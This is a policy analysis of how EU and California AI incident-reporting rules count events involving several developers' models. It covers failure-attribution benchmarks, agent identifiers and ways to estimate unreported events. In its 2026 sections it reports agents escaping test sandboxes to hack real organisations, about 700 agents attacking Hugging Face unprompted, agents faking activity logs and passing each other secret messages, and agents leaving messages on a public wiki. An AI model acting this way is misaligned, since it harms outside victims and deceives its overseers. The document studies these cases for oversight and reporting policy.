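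| 14:04 | Input: another 200 MW gone. Output: hold back the remaining 300 MW | No entry |

P's three entries look like those of a cautious trader in a falling market, and so do Q's two. Neither log contains a reference to another agent, and the blackout happens after the last entry. Only someone who puts the five entries in order can see the two agents reacting to each other until 750 MW has gone. If both firms had used P's model, P would have all five entries and could put them in order itself.

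P will probably read about the blackout in the news, and the Code requires signatories to watch outside sources. But early news stories would be about a power shortage and might not mention AI. P would have to guess that an agent was involved, work out which of its customers trade in that market, and recognize three sensible-looking answers as suspicious. P will most likely learn of its part from the grid operator or the trading firm.

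### Harm without a faulty model

Research on groups of agents suggests that ordinary-looking logs like those in Scenario A could occur in other incidents too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The report also notes that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across a network.

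One of its experiments concerns drivers making way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4 Vision, described pictures of road scenes in words, and each fine-tuned model then chose what its car should do. The two fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while two ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 failed in two of 40.

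The specialised models failed because they followed different conventions, either of which works when everybody follows it. Someone who checked one car's log against that car's own rules would find that it had pulled over correctly.

In another experiment, small errors added up as GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles several times in a row, each time in a new style, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers. GPT-4 had written ten factual questions about each original article, and after each rewrite GPT-3.5 tried to answer them from the new text. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

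That is an average loss of about five percentage points per rewrite. If eight companies' models had each done one rewrite, each developer would have found a modest loss of accuracy in its own log, and none would have had both the original article and the final version. Some of the decline may have come from GPT-3.5 answering questions about jokey text poorly, so the experiment does not measure lost facts precisely.

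Both experiments were small and used only one developer's models, which are now old. They show how models that each do their job can together cause harm, but not how often this happens between different companies' products.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes shops run by separate organisations whose sales agents set prices in the same online marketplace. Each agent learns that its competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. The agents never message each other about prices, so checking the sellers' communications would not reveal the coordination. The report suggests examining the agents' reasoning or having the marketplace watch for prices that rise together.

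Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem a "population-scale monitoring gap". An organisation can see everything its own agents do and still not see the wider pattern they are part of. The trading firms in Scenario A are in this position. P and Q know less than the firms, because they don't see what happens to their models' answers.

Models can also contribute to the same harm without reacting to each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. So P's and Q's agents could misread the same weather forecast and hold back supply at the same time. P might find its own model's mistake and still have no reason to think a competitor's model had made the same one.

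### Can software find the cause?

An investigator with both logs would still need to find which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers have tested whether software can do this. For the reports in this case, the agent matters more at first because it bears on which developer must report, and the step matters later, when a signatory has to analyse the root cause.

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the mistake by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained it. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and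 the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Scores have risen since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a method using Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2% on the part of Who&When with software-designed multi-agent systems. On hand-designed systems, it found the right agent in 63.8% of cases and the right step in 29.3%. A competing method, CHIEF, found the right agent more often on the hand-designed systems, in 72.4% of cases.

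Even the better-scoring tools get more than a quarter of the agents wrong. But the Code's threshold is only a "reasonable likelihood", and a tool that is right about 70% of the time could easily give a provider reason to suspect its model. In California, a result from such a tool would be weaker evidence that the developer had discovered anything.

The benchmarks are also easier than the real task. They give the software a log covering every agent in a run where something is known to have gone wrong, whereas P may not know that anything went wrong or have such a log.

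*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing records matter. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems, with full inputs and outputs for each step. A model that read the complete logs all at once identified the agent responsible for the failure in 62% of cases and the responsible step in 28%. When it saw only what each agent had produced, without the inputs or background information about the system, these scores fell to 51% and 16%. In both tests the model also had the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator may not have.

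Chen and colleagues also re-examined the 184 cases in Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of the cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause from those logs.

In a multi-developer incident, P has its own model's inputs and outputs but nothing from Q's, whereas Chen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information for every agent. P could therefore do better or worse than their 51%. In Scenario B, P has the patient's notes and the summary, so it can easily find its model's mistake once somebody mentions the patient. In Scenario A, P can learn almost nothing from its complete record of its own model.

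Replaying a run can also help. Chen and colleagues' software found the step with 33.3% accuracy when it could re-run the system and test what would have changed, up from 30.3% when it could not. P could re-run its own model on the 14:02 input, but it could not test how Q's agent would have reacted to a different offer.

### One culprit or several

A bigger problem for the reporting duties is that most of these tests have only one correct answer, while on the author's reading both laws can require reports from several developers. Software that names one agent may therefore be correct on the benchmark and still mislead a company about whether it must report.

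The rule that Chen and colleagues use shows how this can happen. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an earlier agent's mistake and missed it, the later agent is responsible. For the hospital tool in Scenario B, this rule would make P's model responsible, because nobody had asked Q's model to check the summary. If the software company had told Q's model to check that the summary covered the patient's kidneys, Q's model would be responsible instead. Yet on the author's reading, both providers owe a report in either version.

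*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, comes closer to the but-for test. The researchers replay a successful run up to a certain point and then insert a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if the mistake turns success into failure. The resulting label is much more reliable than an expert's opinion after the event, but it identifies only the inserted mistake. Another agent that could have prevented the failure but did not gets no label.

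The runs with several agents also seem to be the hard part of the test. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out single-agent runs because software could already find the cause in nearly all of them.

Several researchers have criticised the search for a single cause. A survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), finds that the field has no agreed definition of what it is trying to identify, and that a failure often results from several stages interacting. Human experts also disagree about which agent and step were responsible. Before discussing their differences, the annotators of TraceElephant scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure, which can have more than one reasonable explanation.

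*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can score well without analyzing the failure, because the marked step can be guessed from where such steps usually fall in a log. Scores should therefore count only to the extent that they beat guessing by position.

*POIROT* (2026) suits the reporting duties better because the answer in its test can be any combination of a medical team's seven components, which include agents, equipment and people. For example, a diagnosing agent and a piece of equipment might share the fault. There are 128 possible answers, so a blind guess is right less than 1% of the time. An investigator using a tool like this on Scenario B could get "both models" as an answer, which most of the other tests do not allow.

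In the author's view, these tools can for now justify starting an investigation but not ending one. If a tool attributes the incident to P's model, P has reason to suspect that model. If it attributes the incident to Q's model, P still has to ask whether the harm would have happened without P's.

### Identifiers and shared logs

Better records may help more than cleverer software in identifying which participant caused an incident. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, using agents that communicate through three protocols, the technical rules for finding each other and exchanging messages. In each test, one participant misused its ordinary permissions and the task went wrong. The researchers then ran the same software on two versions of the records to identify the participant responsible.

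Using only the protocols' own logs, the software scored 29.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed culprits and false accusations. With records that linked each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next, it scored 95.5%. For one protocol, the score rose from 0% to 93.9%. That protocol's own logs showed who had connected to whom but not who had acted on what. These were attacks with a known culprit, and all the agents in a run used the same model, so the result can't be applied directly to an accident like Scenario A. But it suggests that knowing how the records fit together helps an investigator a great deal.

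Agent identifiers would supply part of that. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. Some existing technology already does a little of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions the keys and tokens that programs use to log in to online services, and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet but may not reliably identify a particular agent.

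Suppose every offer in Scenario A's electricity market carried an identifier naming the trading firm and the model's developer. The market operator could put the offers in order, find the two agents behind the spiral and tell P and Q. Both would then have a reason to suspect their models, and could report. If the identifier named only the firms, the operator would have to ask them which models they had used. P and Q would still find out if the firms answered, but it would take longer.

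An identifier shows who acted, but an investigator also needs to know what happened. Reid and colleagues describe three things that organisations would have to share to reconstruct an incident:

- a common system of identities, which ties every agent to somebody responsible for it;
- a log that nobody can alter without the others noticing;
- a signed record from each participant of what its own agents did.

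The signature is a cryptographic mark that only the participant can make and anyone can check. It keeps the participant from later claiming to have submitted a different record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

A pipeline is easier to trace, because the software company in Scenario B could give each patient's case a number and attach it to its requests to both models. P and Q could then each find the right entry within minutes of hearing about the death. None of this works for open weights unless the person running them cooperates. In Scenario C, for example, M could leave the identifier off the merged model or copy somebody else's.

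### Privacy, secrets and cost

The most useful records are often the riskiest for companies to share. In Scenario B, they contain a patient's medical notes. A company that sends such data to another organisation can't control what happens to it afterwards. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing names and other identifying details with placeholders and keeping the real values in a separate system. An investigator could still see that the patient had kidney failure, which they need to know, but an unusual combination of illnesses can identify a patient even without a name.

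Trading firms have a similar problem with trade secrets, since an agent's instructions may contain the firm's whole strategy. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends shared logs, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, that would record the sequence of decisions without exposing a company's proprietary logic. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that these logs would make attribution less accurate, because a firm would want to remove information such as its instructions and its agent's inputs, and attribution was less accurate without that kind of information. A reasonable compromise might be to share the times, identifiers and outputs widely, and let an investigator see the rest only after an incident.

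*Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users, and that criminals could steal the identifiers. Identifiers that other agents can see might help developers recognise a multi-developer incident sooner, but in a market they could also make it easier for competing agents to collude. The author would show the identifiers to the market operator but not to the other traders.

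The cost is harder to judge. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity systems for agents as at an early stage in November 2025. It listed their expense, the difficulty of connecting them to existing systems and the risk of tampering as open problems. Reid and colleagues add that large vendors may adopt incompatible standards. That would be a particular problem for multi-developer incidents, which may well involve products from different vendors. The costs and benefits also fall on different people. In Scenario A, the trading firms would pay to keep and share the records, while P and Q would gain little from them and would take on a duty to report.

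Even full cooperation would not settle every dispute, because companies' records can conflict. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) considers a case where a customer's records show that its system blocked an action, but the service provider's records show that the action took effect. Neither log is enough to show which is correct. In Scenario A, one firm's log might show that its agent cancelled the order to hold back 300 MW, while the market's log shows that it did not. The paper proposes that organisations agree in advance on who will decide between conflicting records. Two trading firms that don't know about each other's agents are unlikely to have done that, so the market operator would have to set this out in its rules for all traders.

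## What happened to the incidents of 2026 that touched more than one developer?

Several developers had the same kind of incident in 2026, but none of the well-documented cases was clearly a single incident involving more than one developer's models. The closest was a fault at an outside testing company, which let models from at least three developers break into real organisations in separate events. There is no public sign that any developer sent California a report on a 2026 incident, and a state official said that even the best-known attack did not meet the reporting threshold. In the EU, the Commission has confirmed receiving one incident report, from OpenAI, about an event that involved only agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's.

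### The fault at Irregular

Irregular is an independent company that tests how well AI models can hack. In the tests that went wrong, models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The test machines should have had no connection to the internet, but some did, and the models attacked real organisations.

Three developers disclosed such cases within a week. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest account, and Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) covers OpenAI and Meta.

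| Developer | Who noticed | Who told whom | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, by going back through old test records | Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations on 27 July, but could reach only two | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular told Meta | 5 August |

Anthropic's and Meta's cases had the same source. *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The statement did not cover OpenAI, but OpenAI described the same kind of mistake in Irregular's tests, so its case probably had the same source too.

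The developers divide the blame differently. Meta attributed its case to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said both could have checked the connection beforehand or read the test records more thoroughly. A developer might argue that the tester's mistake, not its own model, caused the harm. On the author's reading of the EU rules, that would be no excuse, for the same reason that P cannot blame the software company in Scenario B.

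Anthropic found three incidents, and OpenAI and Meta add at least one each, so a single cause led to at least five. None of them is a multi-developer incident, because only one developer's models did the damage in each. An investigator should still examine the cause they share, but that cause doesn't make them one incident.

There is one possible exception. Anthropic says that the invented target in one exercise shared its name with a real company's website, and that its model Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company. The invented target in OpenAI's case also shared its name with a real website. If Irregular gave both developers the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same company. Nobody has said that this happened, and neither account names the victim.

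Even if it did, the author would count two incidents unless the models contributed to the same damage, for example because one used passwords that the other had exposed. But neither developer would be able to see the company's whole loss. Anthropic knows that its model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, but it would not know what OpenAI's model took from the same place. In the EU, the size of a loss helps decide whether it counts as serious.

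Google reportedly disclosed a case from Irregular's tests around 19 September, more than six weeks after Meta did. It is unclear whether the same fault caused it, or when Irregular told Google. If the fault was the same, it affected at least four developers.

### How one disclosure led to the next

Each company seems to have learned of its cases because another company had disclosed an incident. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and began a review of its own tests that eventually covered 141,006 test runs. The earliest incidents it found dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

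Anthropic then told Irregular, and Irregular told Meta. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look, and its duty to report under the Code of Practice would probably not have started until it looked.

Readers can therefore infer little about a developer's record from its silence. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers might have had them too. Meta's disclosure came about two weeks later.

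Irregular had run tests for all three developers, so it was in the best position to see that one fault linked the cases. But neither law requires a testing company to report incidents. Irregular promised a paper on how to run such tests safely.

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of incidents privately before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". That suggests a conversation more than a formal report under Article 55, although the Act does not prescribe a form for reports, and an early notice could be the start of one.

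Anthropic may also have been on time. If it became aware on 24 July, when it had identified all three incidents, the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches was 29 July, the day before it disclosed them publicly. The officials said only that the notice came before publication, so it could have arrived before or after the deadline. There is no public sign that Meta notified the AI Office.

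California did not require anyone to report these cases, according to Mission Local. Nobody has described any injury, or damage close to $1 billion.

### Two cases with another developer's model in the picture

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reportedly ran a test in late July in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI both took unauthorised actions. If the Institute tested the models separately, these were two events linked only by the tester, as with Irregular. If one model's actions affected the other's, the test came closer to a multi-developer incident, but it would still need to have harmed somebody.

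A tester with both models' records can answer that question in a way that neither developer can. Neither law requires the Institute to pass the answer to the AI Office or Cal OES. But if the Institute told the developers, each would know enough about its own model to decide whether to report.

In the other case, the Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had stopped a training run after an agent in it queried an outside chatbot on 20 September. It is not clear whose chatbot it was, or whether OpenAI told the company that ran it. If the chatbot used another developer's model, the two developers' models were in contact without either company having arranged it. The two laws overlook that kind of contact, although this instance was small.

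On the known facts, it was still not a multi-developer incident, because the chatbot only answered a question and nobody was harmed. The chatbot's developer also had no way of recognising the event, which would have looked like an ordinary visitor's question in its log. Even if harm had followed, the developer could not have owed a report unless OpenAI had told it what happened.

In California, an agent that evades its own developer's restrictions might fall into the deception category, but that would concern OpenAI alone.

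### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the reporting thresholds are, even though it involved only one developer's models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. KQED cites a Bloomberg report that there were three models.

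For those five days, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into a company but not whose agent it was. OpenAI could match the attack to its own test because it held the records of every agent involved. If another developer's agents had carried out half of the attack, OpenAI could have traced only the half its own agents carried out.

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Herbosch notes that OpenAI also disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

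At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the remarks Mission Local quotes, neither explained which condition the attack failed to meet.

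Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so deception was the only one of SB 53's four incident categories that could plausibly apply. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the attack might meet most of that category's conditions. They considered the hardest to meet to be the requirement that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not deception.

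Evidence that appeared after the hearing strengthens the case for a report. Arnold and Llerena had noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs almost certainly counts as deceiving whoever reads them.

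The remaining question is whether the incident increased catastrophic risk. The limited damage counts against this, but about 700 agents had joined an attack on an outside company without being told to, which counts in favor. The author thinks Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August but has been open to doubt since METR's report. Cal OES does not appear to have revisited it.

The result would probably have been the same if two developers had been involved. If 350 of the 700 agents had run on another developer's model, the harm would have been no greater, so the three categories that depend on harm would still not apply. Under the deception category, each developer would have to ask whether its own agents had deceived it. If only OpenAI's agents had faked their logs, the other developer would have nothing to report, even though its agents had done half the damage.

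In the EU, a second developer would add a second report, provided that the attack was a serious incident at all.

It would also be harder to establish when each developer's reporting period began. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. So even the most detailed independent account does not establish when OpenAI knew enough to have discovered an incident. After a multi-developer incident, an investigator would need that information from two companies.

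It is hard to find out whether OpenAI sent California a voluntary report. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the contents of incident reports through records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

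California has used other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the attack. Separately, Republican attorneys general from several states asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order suggests he did not think the law already covered such incidents.

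### A German wiki and RubyGems

The Commission has confirmed only one incident report, which concerns DseWiki, the German developers' wiki. According to ABC Color, four security researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 of the wiki's pages between 11 May and 2 July, and attributed them to 3,103 agents. The agents stored results there and left messages for later agents.

Outsiders made this case public. According to Mission Local, it was previously undisclosed when Reuters linked OpenAI to it in early September. On 7 September, ABC Color reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving OpenAI's report but would not say when it arrived. The public therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the case before the researchers published their findings or because of them, or whether it met any deadline. Mission Local says that SB 53 did not cover this case either.

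Nothing suggests that another developer's agents took part in DseWiki, so it was not a multi-developer incident, but it shows how one could begin. The researchers attributed the changes to agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and a public wiki is open to anyone's agents. If an agent built on another developer's model had read those messages and acted on them, OpenAI's records would not have shown it, and the other developer's records would have shown a visit to a website.

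According to Euractiv, OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, but the AI Office knows about it and is in contact with the company. The headline says OpenAI did not report the incident as EU rules require, though the article is more cautious.

The two outcomes don't seem to follow a consistent rule. Perhaps OpenAI treated the DseWiki case as more serious, or reported it because the victim was in the EU. Contact with the Office is a poor substitute for a report, because a company answering questions can wait to be asked, while a report under the Code has to cover the nine listed items, including the root cause. As far as anyone has said, the DseWiki and RubyGems cases each involved one developer.

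### What the EU has done since

The Commission could not compel providers to hand over information until its enforcement powers began on 2 August, which may explain why, on 31 July, its officials mentioned only talks. According to Mondaq, the AI Office made its first formal requests on 29 August, in two sets. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations of models.

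The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Irregular cases went wrong in outside evaluation. That may be a coincidence, since the Act has always required providers to evaluate their most capable models.

In October the Commission turned to the incidents. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Meta does not appear to be part of the investigation, although Irregular says that Meta's case had the same source as Anthropic's. If so, the Office is investigating only some of the developers affected by the same fault.

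*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches here. Euronews describes the question as whether the Act covers models that get out of a testing environment. The question is hard because a company may test a model months before putting it on the EU market.

The author thinks that testing a model does not automatically exempt it from the Act. If a company already sells the model in the EU, the model remains on the market while the company tests another copy. An unreleased version may also be covered if it comes from the same pre-training run as a released one. The strongest case for an exemption is a new model from a new pre-training run that the company has used only in its own tests.

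On that view, the duty to report could differ between models in the same event. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face together. If Sol was on the EU market and the unreleased model came from a new pre-training run, OpenAI would have to report because of Sol's part, but might argue that it need not discuss the unreleased model. Anthropic's three incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, so it could have to report some and not others, even though a single fault at Irregular led to all three.

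## What do the official totals show when one event can produce several reports or none?

The official totals will count reports rather than incidents. As of December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have published a total. Cal OES must produce an annual summary starting in 2027, while the AI Act's rules for model providers don't require the AI Office to produce one.

### Three events, eight reports

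The table shows how many reports the developers would have to file under each law if Scenarios A, B and C all happened in Europe in the same year. It counts M as a developer in Scenario C. Each range runs from the narrowest reading of the law to the widest.

| Scenario | EU, author's reading | EU, range | California, author's reading | California, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the trading agents | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
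| B: the hospital tool | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C: the merged model | 2 | 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| All three | 6 | 0 to 7 | 2 | 0 to 4 |

On the author's reading, three events, all in Europe, lead to six reports to the AI Office and two to Cal OES. Someone who treated each report as a separate incident would count six in Europe and two in California.

The number of reports can also fall without anyone breaking the rules. If P and Q never learn that their models ran the trading agents, the AI Office receives four reports instead of six.

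### Forty events, forty reports

A larger invented example shows how a total can look right by accident. Take 40 multi-developer incidents in one year, each involving two developers. Both should report every time, but each does so only half the time, and neither one's decision affects the other's. The chance that both report a given event is 1/2 × 1/2, or one in four. The chance that neither does is also one in four. On average, this gives:

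| Who reported | Events | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers | 10 | 20 |
| Only one developer | 20 | 20 |
| Neither developer | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The 40 reports cover only 30 of the 40 events. Ten events were reported twice and ten weren't reported at all, so the totals match and reporting looks complete.

Duplicate and missing reports cancel out only at this reporting rate. If N events each involve two developers, and each developer reports with probability r, the expected number of reports is 2 × r × N, which equals N only when r is one half. If developers reported 75% of the time, the expected total for the same 40 events would be 60 reports. A newspaper could then announce that AI incidents had risen by half, even though only compliance with the law had increased.

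Now suppose the two developers in each pair always do the same thing, perhaps because they read the same news stories. Both report half of the events, and neither reports the rest. The total is again 40 reports, but 20 events went unreported.

### Estimating the missing events

If officials knew which reports described the same event, they could estimate how many events nobody had reported. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

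For incidents, officials would put one developer from each pair on list 1 and the other on list 2. When the developers decide independently, each list has 20 events, and 10 events are on both. List 1 therefore contains half of the events on list 2. If it contains the same share of all the events, its 20 events are half of the total, which must be 40:

estimated events = (events on list 1 × events on list 2) / events on both lists = 20 × 20 / 10 = 40

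Officials already know about 30 events, so they would infer that another 10 are missing.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that list 1 contains the same share of all events as it does of the events on list 2. If the developers in each pair always either both report an event or both fail to, all 20 events on list 1 are also on list 2. The estimate is then 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, which misses the half of all events that neither developer reported.

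The next table shows four situations that all produce 40 reports.

| What happened | Events reported | Events missing | Events on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 events, and both developers always report | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 events, and each developer independently reports half the time | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 events, and the developers report half of them together and the rest not at all | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
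| 400 events, and each developer independently reports 5% of the time | 39 | 361 | 1 | 400 |

Officials would hold the same 20 matched pairs whether 20 events had occurred and all were reported, or 40 had occurred and half went unreported. They could not tell from the reports which was true. The estimate of 400 is correct, but it depends on a single match, and one more match would reduce it to 200.

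Developers can make similar reporting choices without talking to each other. Suppose half of the 40 events make the news, and each developer reports 90% of those but only 10% of the others. Each still reports half of the events overall. But about 16 events are now on both lists, so the estimated total is about 24, roughly the number officials already know about.

Other problems push the estimate too high. In Scenario B, P is more likely to report than Q because P's model made the visible mistake. If that pattern were common, fewer events would be on both lists. If only five were, the estimate would be 80, twice the true number. The estimate would also be 80 if officials failed to recognise five of the 10 matching pairs.

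Incidents with only one developer can also distort the estimate. Suppose 20 such incidents also happened, their developers reported all of them, and officials could not tell them apart from the rest. Officials would assume that a second developer had failed to report each one. Each list would grow to 30, and the estimate would be 30 × 30 / 10 = 90, when the true number was 60.

The author expects news coverage to have the largest effect, at least after officials begin matching reports reliably, so the estimate would work best as a minimum. In summer 2026, one company's disclosure led others to search their own records, which supports this expectation.

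In aviation, overlapping reports are already useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came from one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Someone must therefore have been able to tell when two reports concerned the same collision, which is presumably easier for a bird strike on a particular flight than for a market spiral reported by two developers.

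### What California will produce

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since the previous summary. Cal OES probably doesn't need to have its first summary ready by that date, because the "on or before" wording appears in a different section, which requires a report from the Department of Technology.

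It is unclear whether Cal OES will count events or reports. Under a literal reading of the law, P's and Q's reports on Scenario C should add one to the total because they concern one critical safety incident. The Attorney General's yearly summary of whistleblowing supports this reading. It must cover "reports from covered employees", so lawmakers apparently used the word "reports" when they meant reports rather than events. The argument for counting reports relies on the word "reviewed", since the law tells Cal OES to review reports, not incidents.

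The author prefers to count events, but Cal OES can do that only if it notices that two reports describe the same event. That should be easy for a billion-dollar cyberattack, even though the reporting form doesn't have to ask about other developers. It would be harder if one person were injured and P and Q each described only what their own model did.

Even when totals count events, the same attack can appear in two consecutive summaries if Cal OES reviews P's report just before it produces one at the end of a reporting year and Q's report just after. Readers could not detect the duplicate from anonymous totals.

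Some incidents may never reach the total:

- Cal OES must leave out information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts its own published safety documents has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. SB 53 puts no such duty on Cal OES, so readers may not learn that anything is missing.
- If Cal OES accepts a federal reporting rule as equivalent to SB 53, developers that follow it may not have to send California anything. If P chose the federal route and Q did not, Cal OES would have only Q's report. There is no sign that Cal OES has accepted such a rule.
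- If a safety engineer at Q tells the Attorney General about an incident that Q has not reported, the engineer's report belongs in the Attorney General's summary, and Cal OES's may not mention the incident.

Keeping the summaries anonymous will also be difficult with so few frontier developers. If a summary mentioned one cyberattack involving two developers and more than $1 billion in damage, anyone who followed the news could probably name both companies. Cal OES may therefore publish less than the law allows.

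SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the summary to the Legislature and the governor but does not mention the public. People should still be able to request the summary, because the law does not exempt it from public-records requests. They should also be able to see when the Legislature receives it, because the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) lists the titles, dates and receiving committees of reports that agencies have submitted under the same procedure. In August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing under SB 53.

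### What the AI Office may publish

The AI Office has no similar duty, but is probably free to publish a total. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act apply to whatever providers submit under Article 55. As adopted in 2024, Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, among other things, but lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings. A total that named nobody would be unlikely to reveal a secret. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not a list of incidents involving them.

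People can request the individual reports under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission can refuse, for instance to protect commercial interests or an investigation, and would probably refuse while it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

So far, the public has learned about individual reports mainly from Commission officials answering journalists. One report, on DseWiki, is confirmed. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission privately about their July disclosures and, according to The Indian Express, were due to send more information. The Office's total for the summer could be one or at least three, depending on whether it counts these contacts as reports.

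The total also depends on whether the Office counts documents or cases, because the Code of Practice requires an initial report, updates every four weeks and a final report. Suppose that P resolves its part of Scenario B after five weeks and Q after 22. P sends at least three documents and Q at least seven, so one death produces at least 10 documents. But the Code also lets a signatory cover several similar incidents in one report, so several deaths could produce a single report.

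### Can anyone match a report in Brussels with one in Sacramento?

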